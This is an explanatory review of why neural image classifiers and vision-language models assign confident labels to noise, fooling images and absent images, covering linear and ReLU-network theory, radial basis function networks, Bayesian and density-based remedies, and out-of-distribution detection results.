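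Chen and colleagues also asked Qwen2-VL to describe 20 of the patches without giving it any options. It described a person every time. The answer format didn't require this, so the forced-choice account doesn't explain it.

Larger models can fail in the same way when there is no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about pictures without attaching the pictures. On average, the models described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions that evaluators commonly add to prompts, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Leaving out an image is different from showing a fooling image, and a model may describe a picture simply because the question assumes there is one. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three sets of test questions when it was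 told that the image was missing and asked to guess.

### Is a definite answer a confident one?

These results concern what the models wrote, and a model can write an assertive sentence without assigning its claim a high probability. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. Its replies to the same question named several different diagnoses, so it cannot have assigned a 99% probability to any one of them, however sure each reply sounded.

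Asking a model to state its confidence doesn't settle the question either. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, asked three models for their confidence on corrupted images. The models were overconfident in most experiments, and their estimates got worse as the corruption became more severe. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared stated confidence with internal probabilities in two small open models on degraded images, and concluded that the internal probabilities signalled errors that the stated confidence did not.

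Internal probabilities can also be misleading. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced images with written descriptions and found that LLaVA-1.5's confidence stayed high while its accuracy fell. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.0884 to 0.2540.

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, come closest to separating which answer a model gives from how confident it is. They asked seven open models whether a given object was in a photograph and let them answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". With no image at all, six of the models never chose "unknown", and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. With images that were three-quarters noise, two models chose it about 80% of the time, one 16%, and the other four hardly ever. But in the original version, which allowed only "yes" or "no", the models gave the two answers similar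 probabilities when there was no image.

This is what we would expect from a forced choice, a definite answer given with almost no confidence. Fooling images are different, because a closed list of labels does not force a network to make one logit about 16 higher than all the others. None of these studies reports how much probability vision-language models give an answer on pure noise, or on an image that a search has optimised for that answer.

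## Why can a network be confident far from its training images?

Nguyen and colleagues suggested that their classifiers gave confident labels to unrecognisable images because the classifiers were discriminative models, which learn only the probability of a label given an image, p(y|x). A generative model also learns how probable images are, either overall, p(x), or within each class, p(x|y).

A discriminative model separates classes by decision boundaries, the sets of images on which two classes tie for the highest score. These boundaries divide up all possible images, not only photographs. Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that the region assigned to a class can be much larger than the region its training images occupy. The model may then label an image far from any boundary with high confidence, even if the image is also far from any real photograph of the class.

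A toy case shows that this can happen without any error in what the model has learned. Suppose an "image" is a single number x. Members of class A are normally distributed around −1 and members of class B around +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classes are equally common. Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of B:

$$p(B \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid B)}{p(x \mid A) + p(x \mid B)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}$$

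At x = 1, the most typical value for B, p(B|x) is 88%. At x = 10 it is 99.9999998%, although fewer than one member of B in a billion billion lies that far out. This probability is correct, because if x = 10 came from one of the two classes, it almost certainly came from B. But p(B|x) does not reflect that neither class produces such a value in practice.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest also using a generative model to compute p(x), the probability of the image itself, and discounting the label whenever p(x) is low. They could not test the idea because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to images as large as ImageNet's.

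The hypothesis explains how a class can end up with a large region, but not why a trained network would be confident deep inside it. In the toy case, the high confidence came from the exact formula, but a real network only has to get p(y|x) roughly right on its training images. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) point out in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that training does not necessarily constrain the network's output anywhere else. Its output there depends largely on the kind of function it computes.

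### Many small changes, one large score

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this function is too close to linear. In a linear classifier, the score of an image x is the weighted sum w·x, and adding a change η to the image adds w·η to the score. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the best way to raise the score is to move every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n pixel values and an average weight size of m, the score rises by

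$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \, m \, n$$

The change to each pixel value stays the same however large the image is, but the total grows with n.

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If the weights average 0.001 in size and each value moves by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 0.1 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 15. In a two-class model, this would raise the confidence from 50% to 99.99997%. An MNIST image has only 784 values, so the same change with the same average weight would raise it from 50% to just 52%.

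Networks with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, but if the average weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the total still grows in proportion to √n.

The effect on the score depends heavily on the direction of each change. If each of the 150,528 values moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.04, compared with 15 when every change lines up with its weight. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the expected effect of such noise on any weighted sum is zero. Faint static therefore does little by itself, and a search is useful because it keeps the changes that happen to line up with the weights.

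Deep networks are not linear, but their designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues tested how well a linear approximation describes such networks by altering MNIST digits in a single step, moving each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that the approximation predicted would increase the network's error. Their main network, a maxout network, was built from units that each output the largest of several weighted sums. It mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. When they moved one digit further and further along such a direction, the ten logits changed in conspicuously straight segments and the predictions became extreme.

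The linear account also explains why different models make the same mistakes, because models trained on the same data should all resemble the same linear classifier. When softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, and a maxout network both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

### Rubbish inputs

An appendix to the same paper applies the argument to what Goodfellow and colleagues call rubbish class examples, inputs that a person would put in none of the categories. A linear score is more extreme far from the training data than near it, so large random inputs should be enough to produce confident labels. To test this, they drew each pixel value independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and counted an error whenever a model gave any class a probability above 50%.

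| Model | Trained on | Noise inputs labelled above 50% | Average confidence on these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate yes-or-no outputs | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Softmax regression, like deep networks, can be confident far from its training images, so depth is not the cause. The exception is the radial basis function network, which does not behave linearly because it scores an image by its distance from stored points.

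Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary searches of 2014 were more elaborate than necessary, except perhaps on ImageNet. That conclusion is premature for MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in their other MNIST tests, about two thirds of the values in such a sample fall outside that range, so unlike the evolved images, a camera could not produce it and an image file could not store it. The labels were also very uneven, with 45.3% of the maxout network's errors on MNIST labelled 5 and none labelled 8. Producing a chosen label took an extra step up the gradient for that class. On CIFAR-10, a single step succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, but only 24.7% of the time for "airplane".

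They also trained a maxout network until it made no errors on this kind of noise. It classified ordinary digits as well as before, but not significantly better. If confident labels on noise and misread digits have the same underlying cause, this training did not remove it. The improvement on noise was also narrow, since noise with one gradient step added still fooled the network.

### An objection to the linear account

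Linearity cannot fully explain adversarial perturbations. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes two artificial classes of 100-by-100-pixel images that a linear classifier separates perfectly. The usual method for making an adversarial perturbation turns an image of one class into a genuine member of the other, so the new label is correct. The paper concludes that the linear account does not predict which classes will be vulnerable.

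Fooling images are harder to rule out in this way. The classifier's score depends on one direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and changes in the other 9,999 don't affect it. Someone could therefore take a member of either class and add any pattern made from those other directions, within the pixel limits, without changing the classifier's confidence. Each class's region is still far larger than the part its members occupy, even though the classifier has no adversarial examples.

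### What happens along a ray

The linear argument is only approximate for deep networks. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a version of it for a broad class of them, called ReLU networks. Apart from pooling, the only non-linear operation in a ReLU network is to replace negative numbers with zero or, in a variant, to shrink them. The class includes convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. The proof has three steps.

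First, such a network is piecewise affine. For a given image, each unit is either on, passing its number forward, or off, passing zero. While the pattern of on and off stays the same, the network only takes weighted sums of weighted sums, which collapse into a single formula:

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

Here f(x) is the list of logits, each row of V holds the weights for one class, and a is a list of constants. The images that share a formula form a region with flat sides. A network with N such units has at most 2^N on/off patterns, so the number of regions is huge but finite. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers, adds more regions, but still finitely many.

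The second step is to multiply an image x by a growing factor s. This brightens the image and moves it along a ray, a straight line that starts at the all-black image. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so a ray that has left a region can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

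Third, inside that last region the logit of class k is s(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. The class with the largest v_k·x gains on every other class at a constant rate as s grows, so its confidence tends to 1:

$$p_k(sx) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k} e^{\,s (v_l - v_k)\cdot x \,+\, a_l - a_k}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1$$

The theorem states that if V has no two identical rows in any region, then for almost every x and any ε above zero, scaling x by some factor s raises the confidence in some class to at least 1 − ε. "Almost every" excludes only the directions in which two classes tie exactly, which make up a zero share of all directions. The condition on V would fail in a region where, for example, every unit in the last hidden layer is off, because the logits are constant there. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak for a normally trained network and knew of no way to train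 a network to violate it. A violation would exempt only the region where it occurs.

Confidence can approach 100% quickly as s increases. Suppose there are ten classes, the constants are zero, and the gap between the highest logit and each of the others grows by 1 for every unit of s. The confidence is then 23% at s = 1, 94% at s = 5 and 99.96% at s = 10.

Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T before softmax, cannot prevent this. Guo and colleagues recommend it for calibrating networks on ordinary test images. In the example above, with T = 10, the confidence reaches 99.96% at s = 100 instead of s = 10. Increasing a fixed T only raises the value of s at which the network becomes this confident, so a confidence threshold also fails once s is large enough.

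Using several networks does not fix this overconfidence. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that, under similar assumptions, several common measures of uncertainty computed from a group of ReLU networks also settle at fixed values far from the data, so moving even further away does not increase the measured uncertainty.

### A classifier that does lose confidence

Hein and colleagues also prove a contrasting theorem for radial basis function (RBF) networks. These give class k the score

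$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} a_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

where the x_l are the training images and γ sets how fast their influence fades. Far from all of them, every term is close to zero, so every class gets almost the same score. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training image, K the number of classes, and A the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed differences between their coefficients. Every class's confidence is then within ε of 1/K if

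$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln \frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)}$$

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, the classifier gives each class a probability between 9% and 11% for any image more than about 2.64 units from every training image. So a classifier can have low confidence everywhere far from its training images, which ReLU networks do not.

Networks that are less confident far from their training images also tend to be less accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a shallow RBF network mislabelled 55.4% of digits altered to fool it, but with an average confidence of only 1.2% in its mistakes. Its average confidence on unaltered digits was just 60.6%. When they tried deeper models built on similar principles, every one that resisted such alterations fitted its training data badly.

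### The limits on pixel values

Pixel values have a maximum, so brightening an image soon takes it outside the range of valid images. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem, which concerns inputs scaled up without limit, therefore does not directly apply to images.

They measured the smallest factor by which random noise had to be multiplied before a normally trained network reached 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). They then moved every out-of-range pixel value to the nearest valid one. The networks were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of the resulting images.

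Scaling uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so a typical clipped image for CIFAR-10 is mostly white with scattered coloured specks. Kumano and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues found similar, nearly blank images by other means. The box is evidently big enough to contain unrecognisable images that get confident labels, but this is an experimental result for four small-image datasets, and the theorem does not imply it.

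### Repairs with guarantees

Several groups have since built classifiers that provably lose confidence far from the data. The first did what Nguyen and colleagues had suggested and took the probability of the image into account. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combine an ordinary classifier with two density models, one for images like the training set ("in") and one for images in general ("out"). If the two kinds are equally common, the confidence in label y is

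$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x, \text{in})\, p(x \mid \text{in}) + \tfrac{1}{K}\, p(x \mid \text{out})}{p(x \mid \text{in}) + p(x \mid \text{out})}$$

Suppose there are ten classes and the classifier alone is certain of its label. If the image is 100 times as probable under the "in" model as under the "out" model, the combined confidence is 99.1%. If the image is equally probable under both, the confidence is 55%, and if it is 100 times as probable under the "out" model, the confidence is 10.9%. Both density models are sums of Gaussian bell curves, and the guarantee requires the "out" curves to be wider. Far from the data, the "out" curves dominate and the confidence approaches 1/K, which is 10% here, though the most likely label never changes.

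This method also guarantees an upper limit on confidence throughout a ball around any chosen image, including valid ones. Meinke and Hein took balls around noise images where their own model's confidence provably stayed below 1.1/K, where K is the number of classes (11% for ten classes). They then searched the same balls for images to which other methods gave high confidence, and every other method failed on at least one dataset. However, if the density models wrongly rate a strange image as familiar, the formula barely changes the classifier's confidence.

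A second approach leaves the images alone and makes the network less certain of its own weights. Normal training produces a single best set. A Bayesian network keeps a distribution over plausible weights and averages the predictions they give. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that doing this for the last layer alone is enough to keep the confidence below 1 in the limit. Let φ be the final representation of an image, and let the last-layer weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. For two classes, the averaged prediction is approximately what a network with the following logit would give:

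$$z = \frac{\mu \cdot \varphi}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\, \varphi^{\top} \Sigma\, \varphi}}$$

Along a ray, φ eventually grows in proportion to distance. The numerator of z and the square root in its denominator then do too, so z levels off. In the limit, the confidence cannot exceed the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)) at t = ‖μ‖/√(πλ/8), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction where the weights are least uncertain.

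How much protection this gives depends on ‖μ‖ and λ. If both are 1, the upper limit on confidence is 83%. If ‖μ‖ is still 1 but λ is 0.01, the limit is 99.99999%, which gives almost no protection.

The experiments are more encouraging than that second figure, except on ten-class MNIST. On noise scaled up 100 times, the average confidence of two-class networks fell from between 98.8% and 100% to between 50.6% and 67.5%, where 50% is ideal. The proof doesn't cover more than two classes, but on noise scaled up 2,000 times the method cut average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 and from 99.5% to 5.9% for CIFAR-100. On ten-class MNIST it only cut the average from 100% to 99.9%. Being "just a bit" Bayesian was not enough there, and treating every layer in a Bayesian way brought the average down to 55.6% in the best case.

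In a follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, the same researchers (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) trace the weakness to how slowly the uncertainty grows. The variance of a logit increases with the square of the distance from the training data, so its standard deviation grows only as fast as the logit itself. They add a random component, equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU units spread over the input space, whose variance is negligible near the data but grows with the cube of the distance. The ratio of the logit to its standard deviation then shrinks towards zero, and all classes end up equally likely, however many there are. Adding the component to a trained Bayesian network doesn't change its average logits.

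Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, return to the "none of these" class and change how it computes its logit. The ordinary classes use weighted sums of the features in the final representation. The extra class uses a weighted sum of their squares, with positive weights only:

$$z_{K+1} = \sum_i w_i\, \varphi_i^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0$$

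When the features become large, their squares become even larger. The paper proves that, for any network, no ordinary class's confidence can then approach 100% along any ray. It also proves that, for ReLU networks, the extra class ends up with the highest score along almost every ray.

Rashid and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar test images and counted how many unfamiliar inputs also passed. Standard networks accepted at least 99.4% of noise inputs scaled up 10,000 times, while the new networks accepted none. The squares made little difference on unfamiliar inputs in the valid range. Averaged over several test sets, the standard CIFAR-100 network accepted 77.2% of these inputs, one with an ordinary "none of these" class accepted 27.5%, and one with the squared version accepted 25.9%. The difference between the two versions was well within the margin of error. The improvement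 on valid images therefore seems to come from the 300,000 random pictures used to train both versions of the extra class, and the guarantee seems to add protection mainly against inputs outside the valid range for images.

### Networks whose scores cannot grow without limit

Many current networks already have a component that stops the logits from growing indefinitely. Layer normalisation takes the numbers in a representation, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, so the result has a fixed maximum length however extreme the input. Rashid and colleagues remark that networks with this component do not reach arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. Batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses, does not limit the logits in this way, because it rescales by averages taken from the training data rather than from the input.

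*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer's outputs stay within fixed limits if it normalises its final representation in this way. Ziomek and colleagues prove a related result for infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. If such a network has a single layer normalisation anywhere inside, its expected output stays bounded however far the input is from the training data. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. In small experiments on curves, ordinary ReLU networks extended the trend at the edge of the training data in a straight line, while networks with one layer normalisation soon levelled off.

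But a bounded score can still be high. ViT-B/16 normalises its final representation of 768 numbers to a length of at most √768, or about 27.7, before any learned rescaling. If the weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can be as much as 27.7 apart, far more than a confident label requires. Gupta and colleagues' pixel search fooled this network, so fooling images don't require the growth that Hein and colleagues describe. It is enough that a discriminative model gives each class a large region and that its scores can add up to a big lead inside the valid range.

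### Would better features prevent the labels?

None of these arguments depends on what the features represent. Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to any ReLU network that meets the condition about rows. Even if a network represents how a starfish's arms are arranged around its centre, its last layer still takes weighted sums, its logits still separate along almost every ray, and it still becomes certain of some label far from the data. A network that relied only on orange texture would do the same. We therefore cannot use these confident labels to tell which kind of network we have, and they are much weaker evidence that a network fails to represent object structure.

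The RBF network made no errors on the rubbish inputs, but it only measures how close an image's pixels are to stored points. Goodfellow and colleagues note that its units are not invariant to any significant transformation, so it generalises poorly. A classifier can therefore have low confidence on noise without being any better at recognising objects in new forms.

The account is less complete for images inside the valid range. It predicts that confident images that look like nothing should exist, but not how easy they should be to find, and a network that used object structure might make them harder to find. It also doesn't predict that an image evolved to score as a "baseball" should have red stitching on a white background, since any pattern that lined up with the weights would have scored well. The stitching is a clue to which features the network uses, and would be just as informative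 if the confidence had been 60%.

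## Do most unfamiliar images get confident labels, or only those found by search?

Searches for fooling images show how confident a network can be about an unfamiliar image in the worst case. To measure how confident it usually is, researchers need unfamiliar images that weren't selected for their confidence scores.

### Noise, blank images and other collections

Hendrycks and Gimpel showed networks random noise and pictures from other collections. They recorded the average confidence and the AUROC, which is the probability that a random familiar test image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. An AUROC of 50% means that confidence does not separate the two kinds of image at all, and 100% means that it separates them perfectly. Some of their results, in per cent:

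| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91 | 90 |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 83 | 99 |
| MNIST | Printed characters | 92 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77 | 88 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56 | 91 |

Unfamiliar images tended to get lower confidence than familiar ones in every row, but the confidence was not low. The CIFAR-100 network averaged 77% on noise, where an even split over its 100 classes would give 1% each, and 66% on the real test photographs it got wrong. The MNIST network averaged 91% on Gaussian noise, but the AUROC was still 90% because the network gave most real digits even higher confidence.

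ImageNet networks do better on simple inputs. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) built 17 "unit tests", each made of 400 synthetic images such as plain colours or noise. They set a cut-off that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and counted how many synthetic images also passed. Their illustrative table covers a vision transformer and two versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. With softmax confidence as the score, all three rejected every black, white, grey or one-colour image and accepted at most 2.2% of the images in two noise tests. Softmax did badly on one other synthetic pattern, where one ConvNeXt accepted 60.5% of the images. For a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 in the paper, the cut-off was 38% confidence, so these networks gave every rejected image a confidence below 38%.

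Yet Gupta and colleagues' pixel search, which starts from an all-black image, fooled a vision transformer for every class. The two studies may have used differently trained transformers, but it seems that an ImageNet network can label a black image with low confidence, then give a label with near certainty once a few well-chosen specks are added.

Some more elaborate detectors did worse than softmax on blank ImageNet-sized images. Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures how far an image's final representation is from the average for each class, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. With this score, both ConvNeXts accepted every black, white and grey image. The usual complaint that softmax is too confident on images unlike the training images is therefore too sweeping.

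Small networks are less reliable. For example, Kumano and colleagues' network labelled a plain red image "plane". Having few classes makes high confidence easier to reach, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Hendrycks and Gimpel's networks averaged 77% confidence on Gaussian noise whether they had 10 classes or 100.

### Drifting towards a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose a general pattern behind the lower confidence. As inputs become less like the training data, they argue, a network's output tends to approach the best guess it could make without looking at the input. They call this guess the optimal constant solution:

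$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here y_i is the label of training example i and 𝓛 is the training loss. The images do not appear in the formula, so f is the same for every example. With the usual classification loss, the solution is the frequency of each label in the training set. If 70 of 100 training pictures show cats and 30 show dogs, the best constant guess is 70% cat and 30% dog. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each class, so the best constant guess is 10% for every class.

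Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered or shifted versions:

- CIFAR-10, tested with noise, blur and other corruptions
- 200 classes of ImageNet, tested on sketches and on artistic renditions
- OfficeHome, product pictures of household objects, tested on clip art, art and ordinary photographs
- two sets of ImageNet categories, one of living things and one of objects, tested on subtypes missing from training (new breeds, for example)
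- skin images, tested on patients from other countries
- faces labelled by age, tested with blur
- Amazon reviews, the only text dataset, tested on reviews by other users

To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not tell the two sets apart, and a score of 1 means it always could. They then measured the distance between the network's predictions and the optimal constant solution. Across the datasets, this distance shrank as the test sets became easier to tell apart from the training set.

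The result applies more to natural shifts and corrupted pictures than to fooling images, since nearly all the test images still showed real objects. The Amazon result is also weaker than it looks, because Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident in their mistakes anyway.

To check whether outputs simply get smaller on unfamiliar inputs, Kang and colleagues used networks that predict a number together with a margin of uncertainty. The predicted uncertainty grew on unfamiliar inputs, as the optimal constant solution requires, whereas a general shrinking of outputs would have reduced it.

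### Why the features shrink

The explanation Kang and colleagues offer concerns what each layer does with the numbers it receives. A layer multiplies its input φ by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, called biases, and applies a non-linear rule σ:

$$\sigma(W\varphi + b)$$

Training makes a layer's weights W respond strongly to the few directions in which the features of training images vary usefully. An unfamiliar image tends to produce features φ that lie partly outside these directions, so Wφ is smaller. The next layer receives this weaker signal, which also matches its weights poorly, so the signal shrinks further from layer to layer. By the last layers, the biases determine most of the output. The biases are the same for every image, and during training they settle near values that produce the optimal constant solution, which is the single output that would give the lowest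 average training loss if used for every image.

Suppose a ten-class network has equal biases for all classes, and its top logit for a typical photograph is 8 above each of the other nine, which gives a confidence of 99.7%. If an unfamiliar image produces features a quarter as strong, the lead falls to 2 and the confidence to 45%. If the features vanish, the confidence falls to 10%.

Kang and colleagues checked each part of this on rotated MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise. The signal Wφ did shrink in the later layers as the shift grew, and a smaller share of each representation lay in the directions that the weights respond to. When they fed zeros into one of the last layers, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. Features weakened in the same way in a ResNet-50 shown sketches and renditions, and in networks with batch or layer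 normalisation.

This tendency can be used to make a network abstain on unfamiliar images. Kang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to predict the reward for each possible action, where a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. The best constant prediction for any one label is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, which is below the 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to it will abstain. As the researchers added noise to pictures of cars, the network abstained more often, although it had never trained on unfamiliar images. A standard classifier, whose loss includes no option to abstain, kept guessing.

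### Certainty on a ray, caution in the box

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network becomes certain of some label when one multiplies an image by a large enough number. Their result concerns inputs whose length grows without limit, so it doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues' proof that simple two-class networks revert to a cautious guess, which covers only inputs up to a fixed length.

In the ten-class example, an unfamiliar image could be as bright as a photograph but have features that fit the weights so badly that the top logit leads by only 0.5, which gives a confidence of 15%. If the biases are negligible, multiplying the image by 16 also multiplies the lead by 16, and the confidence is back at 99.7%. Larger biases would only mean that the image has to be multiplied by more, because they stay fixed while the image's contribution to the logits grows. But an image of medium brightness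 can't be made 16 times brighter, because its pixel values would pass the maximum at about twice their original size. A network can therefore give low confidence to most valid images in a given direction and still give very high confidence to inputs further along it.

This removes the logical conflict, but valid images can still get confident labels. Hein and colleagues found this with noise that they scaled up and clipped, although they chose the scaling factor because it produced high confidence, which is itself a small search.

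Kang and colleagues report two exceptions in an appendix. They altered MNIST digits with the one-step gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues and found that the network's outputs were further from the optimal constant solution than on ordinary digits, even though the altered set was less like the training data. The altered digits also produced larger features at every layer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack pushes an image towards patterns that line up with the weights, which the unfamiliar images in their other experiments lacked. Although these were altered digits rather than fooling images, a search that raises a class score from static or a black image should have the same effect.

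The other exception, which needed no search, was a network that estimated people's ages from their faces. It behaved as expected on blurred pictures. On pictures with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, its features grew and its predictions moved away from the constant guess. It predicted higher ages for noisier faces, and Kang and colleagues speculate that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input that wasn't found by search can therefore get an extreme output if it happens to contain something the network responds to.

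### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) reached a similar explanation in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* by studying how to detect objects from classes outside the training set. A simple method is to reject an image if the network's highest logit is low. They argue that this works mainly because the image lacks familiar features, not because the network detects anything new in it.

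They trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. On average, images from the familiar classes activated about 10 features above a fixed level, while images from the other four activated about 6. In a second experiment, they blurred only the object in each photograph and left the background sharp. A feature whose activity fell must have depended on the object. They then took 857 photographs of unfamiliar objects and worked out which features had lowered the top logit. Nearly all the variation came from features that normally respond to a familiar object and raise the score of its class. In the image with the lowest top logit, weaker activity in these features lowered the logit by 6.2 points, while all other kinds of feature together lowered it by 1.3 points.

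The hypothesis makes predictions that one can test:

- Covering up a familiar object should make it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the familiar objects, the AUROC for telling them from new ones fell from 67% to 54%.
- Training on extra classes should help, because it gives the network more features to miss. With 80 additional CIFAR-100 classes, the AUROC rose from 76% to 89%.
- The top logit should beat Mahalanobis distance, which also counts features that have nothing to do with the class. It did on all five of their tests, by 88% to 60% on CIFAR-10.

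The last prediction does not hold for every network. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on photographs of 64 kinds of things that are not ImageNet classes. The best combination they found was Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Such a network's features may be rich enough for distance to be informative.

If confidence depends on familiar features, an unfamiliar image can get a confident label by having some of them. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses "familiarity trap" for new categories that resemble old ones closely enough to get confident labels. The best detector in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests accepted 98% of photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often take for sea lions, and 84% of photographs of doughnuts, which they take for bagels. These images were also unselected. So how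 strange an image looks to people is a poor guide to a network's confidence in it, and a photograph of a doughnut is more likely than static to get a confident wrong label.

A search can supply the missing features. Dietterich and Guyer expected existing attack methods to raise at least one logit very easily and so hide a new object from detection, but they did not test this. Later work on related detectors supports their expectation. In one configuration tested in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026), a CIFAR-10 detector's AUROC fell from 91% without an attack to 45% under one kind of attack and 19% under another. Both attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector usually scored unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial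 Generation of Outliers* (2022) searched for unfamiliar images that ten strong detectors would accept, and every detector did notably worse in more than one of the tests. One detector confidently accepted pink or cyan images.

### How large is a confident region?

If typical noise gets modest confidence and a search easily finds noise that gets very high confidence, the high-confidence regions must lie close to a great many images. Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the size of these regions. They collected many samples from each class's region by running their gradient ascent from static, stopping each run once the confidence passed 0.9.

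To describe how the samples spread out, they used the participation ratio. Any cloud of points has a set of perpendicular directions in which it varies independently, and λ_j is the variance in direction j. The ratio is

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If a cloud's variances in three directions are 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If they are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction. If only one variance is above zero, the ratio is exactly 1. The ratio is therefore a rough count of the directions in which a cloud varies substantially.

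| Network | Numbers per image | Ratio for the confident region | Ratio for photographs of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The threshold was 0.8 for ImageNet and an image-caption similarity of 0.6 for CLIP. CLIP's figure was as high for the caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, was at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs.

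Salvatore and colleagues interpret the ratio as a dimension. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they conclude that networks assign each class exponentially many images that people would not. They call this "exponential misalignment" and also use it to explain adversarial perturbations. If the region for "cat" fills almost all of image space, every photograph of a dog must be close to that region.

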